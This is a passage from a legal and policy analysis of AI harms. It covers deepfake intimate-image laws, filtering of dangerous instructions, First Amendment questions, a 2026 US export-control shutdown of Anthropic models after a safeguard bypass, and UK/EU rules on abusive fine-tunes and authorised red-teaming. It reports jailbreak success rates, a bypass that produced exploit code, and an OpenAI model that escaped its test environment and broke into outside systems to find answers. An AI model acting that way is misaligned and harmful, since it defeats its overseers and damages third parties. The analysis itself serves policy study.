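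The definitions also leave a gap. Masnick recalls that many of the pictures put people in bikinis. The American Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a bikini picture falls outside it. The British definition includes a person wearing only underwear, and lawyers could argue about whether a bikini is close enough to underwear.

None of the four rules would require xAI to stop Grok from making such pictures. Changing the model or its filters affects every user, whereas a prosecution deals with one user and a removal request with one picture. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer, because it requires social media platforms to take steps to prevent illegal intimate images from appearing. But Wiggin reports growing concern that some chatbots fall outside the Act. A chatbot that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it has not published anything a platform could remove.

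A hosted model at least leaves records. Masnick notes that police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Someone who made the same images with a downloaded model would have left no such records.

### Dangerous instructions

Against dangerous instructions, a legislature can punish the reader's crime, make providers filter their models' answers, or let victims sue afterwards.

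Punishing the reader of a harmful output restricts everyone else the least. A person who gets instructions from a chatbot and buys ingredients for an attack may be guilty of an attempt or a conspiracy. In Britain, keeping the answer may itself be an offence under section 58. These laws work best when the police have time to act and the offender fears prison. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself just before the blast. The threat of prison would hardly have deterred him. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already public on the internet, so a filter might not have stopped him either.

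Filtering can work before anyone commits a crime, and filters on hosted models have improved. In early 2025 Anthropic tested *classifiers*, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. With classifiers in place, the success rate of 10,000 automated attempts to get round the model's safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Four people still got past every level of a public challenge within about a week. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. Finding one for biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

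Even an accurate filter can block more innocent requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, 100 of which seek real help with a weapon. A filter that blocks 95% of those and 0.4% of the rest stops 95 dangerous requests and about 4,000 innocent ones. Blocking that many innocent requests is worthwhile if the weapon could kill thousands of people, but not if the filter is meant to stop requests about lock-picking.

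A user can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the user would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. A provider worried about harm that a single holder could cause therefore has to detect repeated attempts and close accounts, as well as filter each message.

A law could punish a provider for every forbidden answer, or it could require the provider to test its filters, report the results and fix the failures it finds. No filter stops everything, so punishing every forbidden answer gives providers a strong reason to refuse any question close to a forbidden subject. Requiring tests and fixes makes more sense, though the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a serious test from an easy one.

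Holding developers liable after harm occurs does not require legislators to list forbidden subjects. Tone cites a tracker listing nearly 100 American liability cases against AI developers. A Florida pastor blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice, and a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide.

Many of these plaintiffs rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful. Courts have refused to extend this rule to ideas, as in the case of the mushroom encyclopedia. To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show both carelessness and a duty of care, which a psychiatrist owes a patient but a stranger giving advice usually does not. Tone thinks most chatbot answers resemble a book or a stranger's advice. Developers cannot check every answer, so broad liability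 would lead them to stop their chatbots from discussing whole subjects.

The comparison with a stranger is weaker for long personal conversations. A stranger usually has no written record of everything the user has told him, and no team that can measure how often his advice goes wrong. Tone accepts that repeated warnings to a developer would make harm easier to foresee, but argues that courts should still hesitate to impose a duty.

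Liability suits harm from a model's actions better than harm from information it gives. In one internal test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into other organisations' systems to look for the answers. Existing law deals with that kind of damage.

Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive for a company when many people suffer from similar bad advice. They are a poor defence against a catastrophe, because compensation comes too late and the company may not have enough money to pay it.

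### Whether outputs are speech

In the United States, how the law can treat harmful outputs depends partly on whether a model's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. If they do, a law that restricts them based on their content must usually pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the government needs a compelling reason and must restrict as little speech as it can.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, argues that outputs deserve this protection, and one of its two reasons is the public's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it had overturned a bookseller's conviction under a rule that held him responsible for every book in his shop, because such a rule would lead him to sell only books he had checked,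 and readers would lose the rest. Barthold concludes that Americans may read a model's answers whatever their source, and that a government may not evade this right by pressing AI companies to censor themselves.

The other reason is that AI companies have editorial control. They choose their models' training data, training goals and limits, much as a newspaper editor chooses articles. When Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google's choices, and Google changed them.

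Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that speech requires someone who intends to communicate. A general-purpose model calculates which words are likely to come next and means nothing by them. Without a speaker, they argue, there is no speech for a user to receive. They say that no binding American decision protects material made without significant, intentional human involvement, and cite a court that declined to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of a talking cat. They would allow some protection if a developer directed its model to produce a particular message, but not if it only added a minor filter.

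The two views would leave a legislature with very different powers.

| Law | If outputs count as speech | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Providers must block instructions for weapons of mass destruction | Possible if the government proves a grave danger and the law covers little else | Possible for any reasonable purpose |
| A developer needs a licence before releasing a model | Probably invalid as a prior restraint | Possible |
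| Developers pay for harm from careless advice | Possible only in narrow cases | Possible under ordinary liability rules |
| Chatbots may not criticise the government | Invalid | No obvious obstacle in free-speech law |

The last row is a serious problem for Atkinson and colleagues. A government that could dictate chatbots' political answers would control much of what people read, and the model's lack of intent would not matter to those readers. Barthold's argument has gaps too. The propaganda and books in the older cases had human authors, unlike a chatbot's answers. The comparison with an editor also makes little sense for an answer the company tried to prevent, such as a bomb recipe that gets past a filter.

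Courts have not resolved whether AI outputs count as speech. In 2025 a federal trial judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech at that stage. The parties later settled. xAI has since sued to challenge Minnesota's ban on undressing tools under the First Amendment, and Masnick considers the lawsuit well founded.

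A court could protect readers without deciding that a machine speaks, which seems the better course. American legislators would be wise to write rules that could survive strict scrutiny. A rule on instructions would therefore cover a short list of subjects and require proof that an answer would remove a real obstacle for an attacker. Rules on publishing intimate images are more likely to survive, because the supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent even under strict scrutiny, though realistic fakes might raise new arguments.

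### Drafting an output rule and noticing when it fails

Rules on intimate images should start with publication and removal, because the harm is clear and the picture is visible. A legislature that also punishes private creation should say whether a prompt counts as creation or as a request, and whether the law covers bikini pictures and obvious fakes. The American Act covers neither, although a crude fake can humiliate someone too. For dangerous instructions, a duty to test and repair filters suits the few subjects where one reader could do enormous harm, and liability suits more ordinary injuries.

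A removal duty may be failing if platforms take down many lawful pictures. The American Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith and penalises one that leaves an unlawful picture up. It gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest the removal. A critic told CyberScoop that the large fines encourage platforms to remove whatever anyone complains about. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises Congress for passing the law with little debate despite such concerns.

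Britain lets platforms reject bad reports, and the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says ministers may later require more evidence from people who report pictures. But the government wants a single report to remove a picture from many platforms and block every new upload, so a mistaken report would have the same effect across those platforms. Regulators should publish how many removed pictures platforms later restore, and check a random sample of the rest, since many people will never appeal.

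Private generation is harder to measure, because a fall in reported pictures may only mean that people have stopped posting them. If prosecutors use a creation offence only against people who also published their pictures, the offence adds to those people's sentences but does not reach people who keep their pictures private. Surveys of victims and evidence from seized devices would better show how much remains hidden, and could also show whether users are leaving hosted services for downloaded models.

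Regulators can measure refusals of lawful requests by asking each new model the same set of questions from nurses, chemists and novelists. If refusals rise while expert testers get past the filters as easily as before, the rule is making the model less useful without making it safer. Some users who are refused will switch to open-weight models that have no filter.

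## Decide whether to restrict access to hosted models

Besides filtering a hosted model's answers, a government can restrict who may use the model. The United States did this in June 2026 by applying export controls to two of Anthropic's models. For almost three weeks, no member of the public anywhere could use the more widely available of the two.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls on goods, software and information that have both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs separate, stricter controls on military items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the purpose.

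Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the country in any manner, including by file transfer, is an export. The rule on *deemed exports* also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This complicates sharing test results with foreign experts in the same American office. A colleague on a work visa counts as foreign, but citizens and lawful permanent residents do not.

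*Technology* here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either of them in speech or writing.

| What the foreign person gets | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Technology or source code | Deemed export | Export |
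| Object code, the version a machine runs | Not a deemed export | Export |
| Use of software on an American server | Not an export, on BIS's view before June 2026 | Not an export, on the same view |

The exclusion for public information also covers software, and posting something on an open website is enough to qualify, as long as people may pass it on freely. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists a few exceptions that came out of the disputes over encryption and gun files. Files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun stay controlled even after somebody posts them, and so does some encryption software. A printed book of encryption code is still exempt, as Philip Zimmermann expected.

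### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block dangerous security requests and, deliberately, many harmless ones. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

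Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive told officials about this.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or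 other countries of concern could use the models, but gave no technical details.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the department privately informs one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

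Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Officials had so far described their evidence only orally.

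Anthropic later ran the same comparison on other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, older models. If those results are right, this bypass added almost no risk, and a foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a Chinese model.

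The government may have had a broader worry, that a bypass exposing something minor could soon lead someone to a worse one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks most of a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the export lawyer's case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits afterwards. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, particularly because access to a hosted model can be restored quickly, but it weakens with each week that passes without published evidence.

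Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 only. Selected companies could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements later. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

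Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more innocent coding and debugging requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Because Lutnick dropped the licence requirement completely, these promises are not conditions of any licence, and officials must rely on Anthropic's word and the possibility of another letter to see them kept.

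### Whether giving access is exporting

To defend the letter in court, the government would have needed to show that an AI model is a controlled item and that letting someone use it is an export.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A 2025 control on weights, which BIS never enforced, formally ended in November 2026. Technology has to be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify such an item.

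The second point is harder for the government. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes BIS's 2016 explanation that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also told companies that customers could use software over the internet without anyone exporting it, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

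A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. BIS's later rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, from November 2026, seems to be written so that BIS doesn't need that power. It requires a licence for supplying the chips to a data centre, not for each customer's connection (BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

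Commerce's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can use distillation, training their own models on a hosted model's answers without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models. If export controls exist to keep a capability from leaving the country, it seems artificial to restrict access to the weights but not to the answers.

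The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover object code. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release either.

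The comparison helps Anthropic more with a Brazilian engineer in Texas than with a user in Beijing, because the exception for object code covers only foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export. For the user in Beijing, Anthropic would do better to argue that only the model's answers crossed the border.

The letter's ban is also a poor match for the risk of distillation. Distillation takes a great many questions, which a provider can look for and limit, but the letter barred foreigners from asking even one. Distillation also wasn't the danger that started the dispute. A spy who gets Fable to find a flaw in a bank's software has benefited from the capability without acquiring it, much as if he had hired an expert. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology, and most export law concerns things people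 can possess.

The regulations do apply to certain activities by Americans that assist foreign military-intelligence users, even if no controlled item is transferred. An order based on that provision might have barred Anthropic from serving the Chinese or Russian intelligence services Lutnick was worried about, but the provision would have been a strange basis for blocking ordinary users in countries such as Portugal.

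Lutnick instead relied on a neighbouring rule, which lets BIS require licences when an item may reach military-intelligence users in specified countries, and on a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technology. The military-intelligence rule does not explain a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown thinks officials had some factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but calls the requirement's reach unprecedented. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

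In a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether he had followed the statute's consultation process for identifying emerging technologies and whether unrestricted models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

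The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked the exclusion for published software, because so many people already had access to Fable. This argument looks weaker than the one about release, because the public could use Fable but could not copy it or pass it on. The exclusion would fit much better if Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download. Perversely, a developer that gives up all control over its model may therefore be safer from this kind of order than one that keeps its safeguards in place.

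Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal-software company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the directive, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). The controls ended a week later and Legion dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the government's legal theory, so another Commerce Secretary could try it again. The theory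 would probably fail on the text of the regulations, at least for ordinary users inside the United States.

### Answers as controlled technical data

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower and legally stronger theory, that a model's individual answers may count as technology if they contain information needed to make or use something on a control list. This removes the difficulty over release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The June letter did not rely on this theory.

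Export law controls information based on its content, regardless of who or what produced it. A working design for a missile guidance system is controlled technical data whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute argue this in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, and they tested whether public models produce such data.

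Researchers asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment on the State Department's list. They asked plainly and did not try to trick the models. An expert who used to help the State Department decide which items belong on the list then judged the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category.

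The test shows that the legal problem is real, but not how large it is. The researchers meant it as a proof of concept and did not measure how often such answers occur. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them. The team also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An answer can also meet the legal definition without giving a foreign arms programme much it doesn't already have.

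Many answers repeat public information, which export controls don't cover. But a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published. The government made much the same argument against the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. Sending an answer to one user does not publish it, even if anyone could have asked the same question. The State Department's rules also recognise fewer ways of making information public than BIS's do, so an answer could be exempt under BIS's rules but controlled under the State Department's.

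If a hosted model sends a controlled answer to a user abroad, someone has exported it. The user can't be the exporter, because he is the recipient. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States who has the authority to determine and control the sending. The researchers conclude that this is the company that runs the model, since it chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access. A prosecutor under Britain's law on intimate images would look first to the user who typed the prompt, whereas under export law the provider would be responsible. Civil penalties under export law do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked its model.

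Complying would be extremely difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled. If a provider returned a million technical answers a day and each took two hours to classify, it would need 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. Software could do part of the work, but the provider would also need to know each user's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, might be a deemed export to a South African in Ohio, and might be forbidden for a Russian in Moscow. Users can lie about both, and those the rules are meant to stop have the most reason to.

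If a provider refused every question that comes near a control list, engineers and students would lose a great deal, because the lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing. Chinese models would still answer those questions. The Law Reform Institute's researchers would rather have the government choose the most sensitive subjects, accept that no filter is perfect, and check whether foreign models already give the same answers. This is the right approach, and a filtering rule needs a similar short list of subjects anyway.

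A developer can more easily control how its own employees use its models. Its unreleased models may be stronger than its public ones and have fewer safeguards, but the developer knows who these users are. Universities and defence firms already handle controlled information with logs, staff screening and limits on access, and an AI company could do the same without excluding its foreign researchers.

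### Restrictions that a provider can apply

The June shutdown shows how much control a host keeps over a model. Anthropic withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which no developer could do with weights people had already downloaded. But a rule about foreigners ended up applying to every American as well. In Anderljung and Hazell's calculation, a total shutdown has no precision, because it stops a bank's security team as well as the thief. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

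Checking passports would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many people reach a model through another company's product, such as a sales platform or a coding tool that sends requests to the model automatically. Anthropic may know which company pays for access but not which of that company's employees, or its customers' employees, is using the model. A hostile intelligence service can also find an American citizen to open an account for it.

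An access rule can use other criteria.

| Access depends on | What the provider has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The citizenship of everyone who uses the model, even through another company's product | The provider may have to shut out everybody |
| Membership of an approved list | Whether the customer is on the list | Small or unknown defenders are left out, and whoever writes the list has great power over them |
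| The request | Whether it asks for something dangerous | False alarms and bypasses |
| The amount of use | How much a group of linked accounts sends | No protection against a single damaging answer |

Anthropic's original arrangement combined the second and third criteria, and the government's partial exemption of 26 June returned to the second. That combination suits a capability like finding software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Limits on the amount of use would suit efforts to prevent distillation. Providers are least able to apply the nationality criterion, and nationality is a weak indicator of what a person intends to do.

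Approved lists carry their own risk. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day of the partial exemption. Two leading developers were therefore waiting for official approval to reach their customers, although Congress had passed no licensing law and an executive order of 2 June had described cooperation as voluntary. A company left off such a list has no published criteria to meet and nowhere obvious to appeal.

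An emergency power over hosted models is still worth having, because a shutdown is quick and reversible. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own authority, and require them to show a judge their evidence for a longer suspension. That evidence should have to show that the model gives attackers something that other available models do not. The judges in *Bernstein* asked for similar limits on encryption licences. Under rules like these, a comparison such as the one Anthropic ran on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 would have come in the first week, and Fable 5 would probably have been available again before that week ended.

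## Decide how to treat fine-tunes and tools made for harm

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on the company's own servers, but nobody can switch off a fine-tune that a stranger made on a home computer and shared as a file. Britain and the EU have responded with rules that penalise people for making or supplying an image generator meant for abuse, even without proof that it has produced any images.

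A rule against tools made for harm can help where a rule against abuse images fails. If a man generates such images on demand, police who search his laptop may find a fine-tune but no images. But legislators have to distinguish a tool made for harm from an ordinary tool that somebody misused, and the two files may be almost identical.

### Harmful fine-tunes on public repositories

In 2025, Oxford researchers counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on two repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, with most of them on Civitai. The researchers worked from metadata, such as the tags and descriptions that uploaders gave their files. About 96% of the models depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many descriptions indicated that the model was intended for making sexual pictures.

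This kind of count misses any model whose uploader disguised its subject, and it includes models that some people used only for clothed fan pictures. The nearly 15 million downloads average about 430 per model. One collector can download hundreds of models, so the total does not show how many people used them.

Shalmoli Ghosh and colleagues studied demand through Civitai's "bounties", which let users offer payment for a model or picture they want. Over 14 months, requests for adult content grew to more than half of all bounties. About 20% of requesters made roughly half of the requests, and deepfake requests were even more concentrated.

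In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment firms and new legislation. Its card processor stopped serving it the same month. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Other banned models ended up in the archive that supplied nearly all the sexual fine-tunes people shared on 4chan.

The ban probably still reduced casual use, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Payment firms can act across borders and faster than a court. But they are accountable to nobody outside the company, so a site that loses its card processor cannot appeal to a judge.

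The trade in fine-tunes for child abuse images is smaller and more secretive. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders train ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on the likeness of one child, and sell the results at a significant profit. The Internet Watch Foundation found an anonymous webpage with links to models of 128 named victims of abuse. Because these models exploit real victims, the case for a rule against creating them is much stronger than the case for a rule against creating a picture of an invented child.

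### Three legal designs

Britain has written one offence for tools that make child abuse images and another for "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate pictures of adults. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, and point (bb) covers child abuse material.

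| | UK: child abuse image-generators | UK: nudification tools | EU bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | Placing on the market, putting into service, using |
| How the law identifies the tool | Somebody made or adapted it for creating the images | A reasonable person would think it was made or supplied for that use | It is intended for that use, or foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards |
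| Main defence | No knowledge and no cause to suspect (possession and supply only) | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | None needed if a general system has adequate safeguards |
| Sites that store users' files | Exempt until they know, then must act promptly | The same | General EU law on hosting applies |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) |
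| Status in early December 2026 | Not in force | In force since 29 June 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The child abuse offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers all three control points. It applies to any "thing", including a program, electronic information or a service, that helps to create the images. It therefore covers a full set of weights, a small add-on file, and a website that runs the model for its customers. Prosecutors do not have to show that the weights contain an image, the point on which Getty's copyright claim failed.

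Prosecutors have to prove what the tool was made for, but not that the person who had it knew this. A defendant charged with possession or supply has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received the file without asking for it also has a defence if he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The maker has neither defence, but has little need for one because it is difficult to adapt a model for this purpose by accident.

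This burden of proof could be harsh on people who collect model files, since nobody can tell what a file does by looking at it. A person might download a bundle of 500 add-ons with meaningless names and not know that one of them was trained on abuse images. A jury would presumably ask where the bundle came from, because a person has far more reason to be suspicious of files from a forum for abusers than of files from an ordinary art forum.

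Websites that store users' files get more protection than other suppliers. An ordinary supplier loses the defence if they had reason to suspect, but a website loses its exemption only once it knows and fails to act promptly. A repository that never checks its uploads could stay protected longer than one that does. The exemption covers only storage and transmission. Civitai lets users run models on its servers. A site that runs an abusive add-on for its customers is supplying a service, so it would have to rely on the ordinary defence.

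Ministers decide when most provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* take effect, and the official online text still marks section 72 as not in force. Someone who trains a model on real abuse images is already breaking the law by possessing them, but selling the finished model is not yet an offence under this section. The Act also extends an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover guides on creating abuse images, but that extension is not in force either. The Internet Watch Foundation found such a guide in 2023, which explained how to train a model on one's own collection of abuse images.

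The nudification offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, took effect first. It does not cover possession, so someone who has an undressing app on his phone but no pictures commits no offence under it. If he uses the app on someone who has not consented, the separate offence of creating an intimate image applies. It seems right to punish possession of tools for child abuse images but not of undressing apps. Undressing apps cause harm on a large scale because they have many casual users, some of them schoolchildren, and a rule on the few people who supply the apps can reduce that harm without criminalising everyone who downloads one. Tools for child abuse images have almost no lawful use, so a possession rule restricts little legitimate activity, and it lets the police act against someone who deletes every picture.

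A supplier cannot avoid liability for the nudification offence by calling the product a "fashion preview". The court asks what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances, which could include the advertising, sample pictures and price list. The Home Office published its non-statutory guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), three and a half months after the offence came into force. Both offences apply to British citizens and companies that act abroad. Foreign developers with no British presence are much harder to prosecute, and payment firms may have more influence over them than the police do.

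The EU bans treat the supplier of a general system differently than British law does. Whatever its purpose, a company may not put a system on the market if intimate or abusive material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Had this rule applied when Grok was editing pictures to undress people in the comments on X, regulators could have demanded better safeguards from xAI. The rules on publishing or removing pictures would not have let them do that. The EU rule would not have covered every picture, because its ban on images of adults applies only to realistic images of intimate parts or sexual activity, and a picture that puts someone in a bikini usually shows neither.

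The EU bans also have gaps that the British offences do not. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, which people can use, from a model, which is only a component of one. A bare add-on file on a repository may not count as a system. It may also not count as a product on the market, because the Act says supply can be free but must be part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an undressing add-on could argue that he is not engaged in one.

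The ban on use has a similar limit, because it applies to a *deployer*, and the Act's definition leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law is a more natural way to deal with a man who uses AI to make a nude image from a photograph of his neighbour, though a regulator might argue that a crime is never purely personal. The EU bans are best suited to identifiable companies with revenue and European customers.

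### How testers stay within the law

Testers have to ask an image model for child abuse images to find out whether it will produce them. In Britain, a tester whose request succeeds may have committed a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation complains in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that this made it difficult to check products properly.

The 2026 Act lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise. Authorised testers may investigate whether someone has adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or check whether an ordinary tool can make it. Ministers can attach conditions, make it an offence to break them, charge fees and withdraw permission. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and child-protection charities as possible testers. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defence,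 according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

The first version of the power covered only child abuse images. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a letter to another peer, the minister Hanson explains that the government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and advice on grooming children. Including advice matters because chatbots can give it without producing any picture. In the House of Lords, a speaker argued that testing would let companies find their models' weaknesses and design out harmful outputs (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

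Requiring permission in advance makes sense for this material. The Budapest Convention exempts anyone who tests computer security without a criminal purpose, but a similar exemption here would encourage people to collect abuse images and call it research. The drawback is that an independent academic has to wait for a minister's approval, perhaps to test a product whose maker doesn't want it tested.

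The list of offences that the defence can cover includes the offence on child abuse image-generators and the offences of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult, but not the nudification-tool offence. This gap does not affect a tester who only runs somebody else's app, because use is not part of that offence. But a researcher who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily it becomes an undressing tool has arguably adapted one. The researcher could argue that a reasonable person would see an experiment, or that keeping the file offline was a reasonable step to prevent misuse. Either argument might well succeed, but a cautious university lawyer may not want to rely on it. Ministers can and should add the offence to the list by regulation.

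They should also authorise testers before they bring section 72 into force, or the new offence could deter testing for the danger it addresses. The power permits testing but does not require developers to do it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* mentions campaigners who think the government should go further.

The EU's ban on child abuse systems does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a lawful reason to act. The regulation's recitals (introductory notes) give *red-teaming*, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, as an example. A company that tests in several countries may therefore find the same work protected in one and legally doubtful in another. The ban on intimate images of adults has no such exception, but testers can usually avoid the problem by using pictures of adults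 who have consented.

### Whether open-weight developers answer for other people's misuse

Developers who release weights worry about the EU's rule on missing safeguards, because other people can remove the safeguards. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its requirements, but not from the bans in Article 5.

Suppose a small company releases an image model for free, after removing nudity from the training data and adding a filter. A stranger deletes the filter and trains an undressing add-on. The company is responsible only if the model foreseeably produces such pictures "without requiring significant technical modification", and the regulation does not define that phrase. Deleting a filter can take one line of code, so a company that relied on the filter alone would probably be held responsible.

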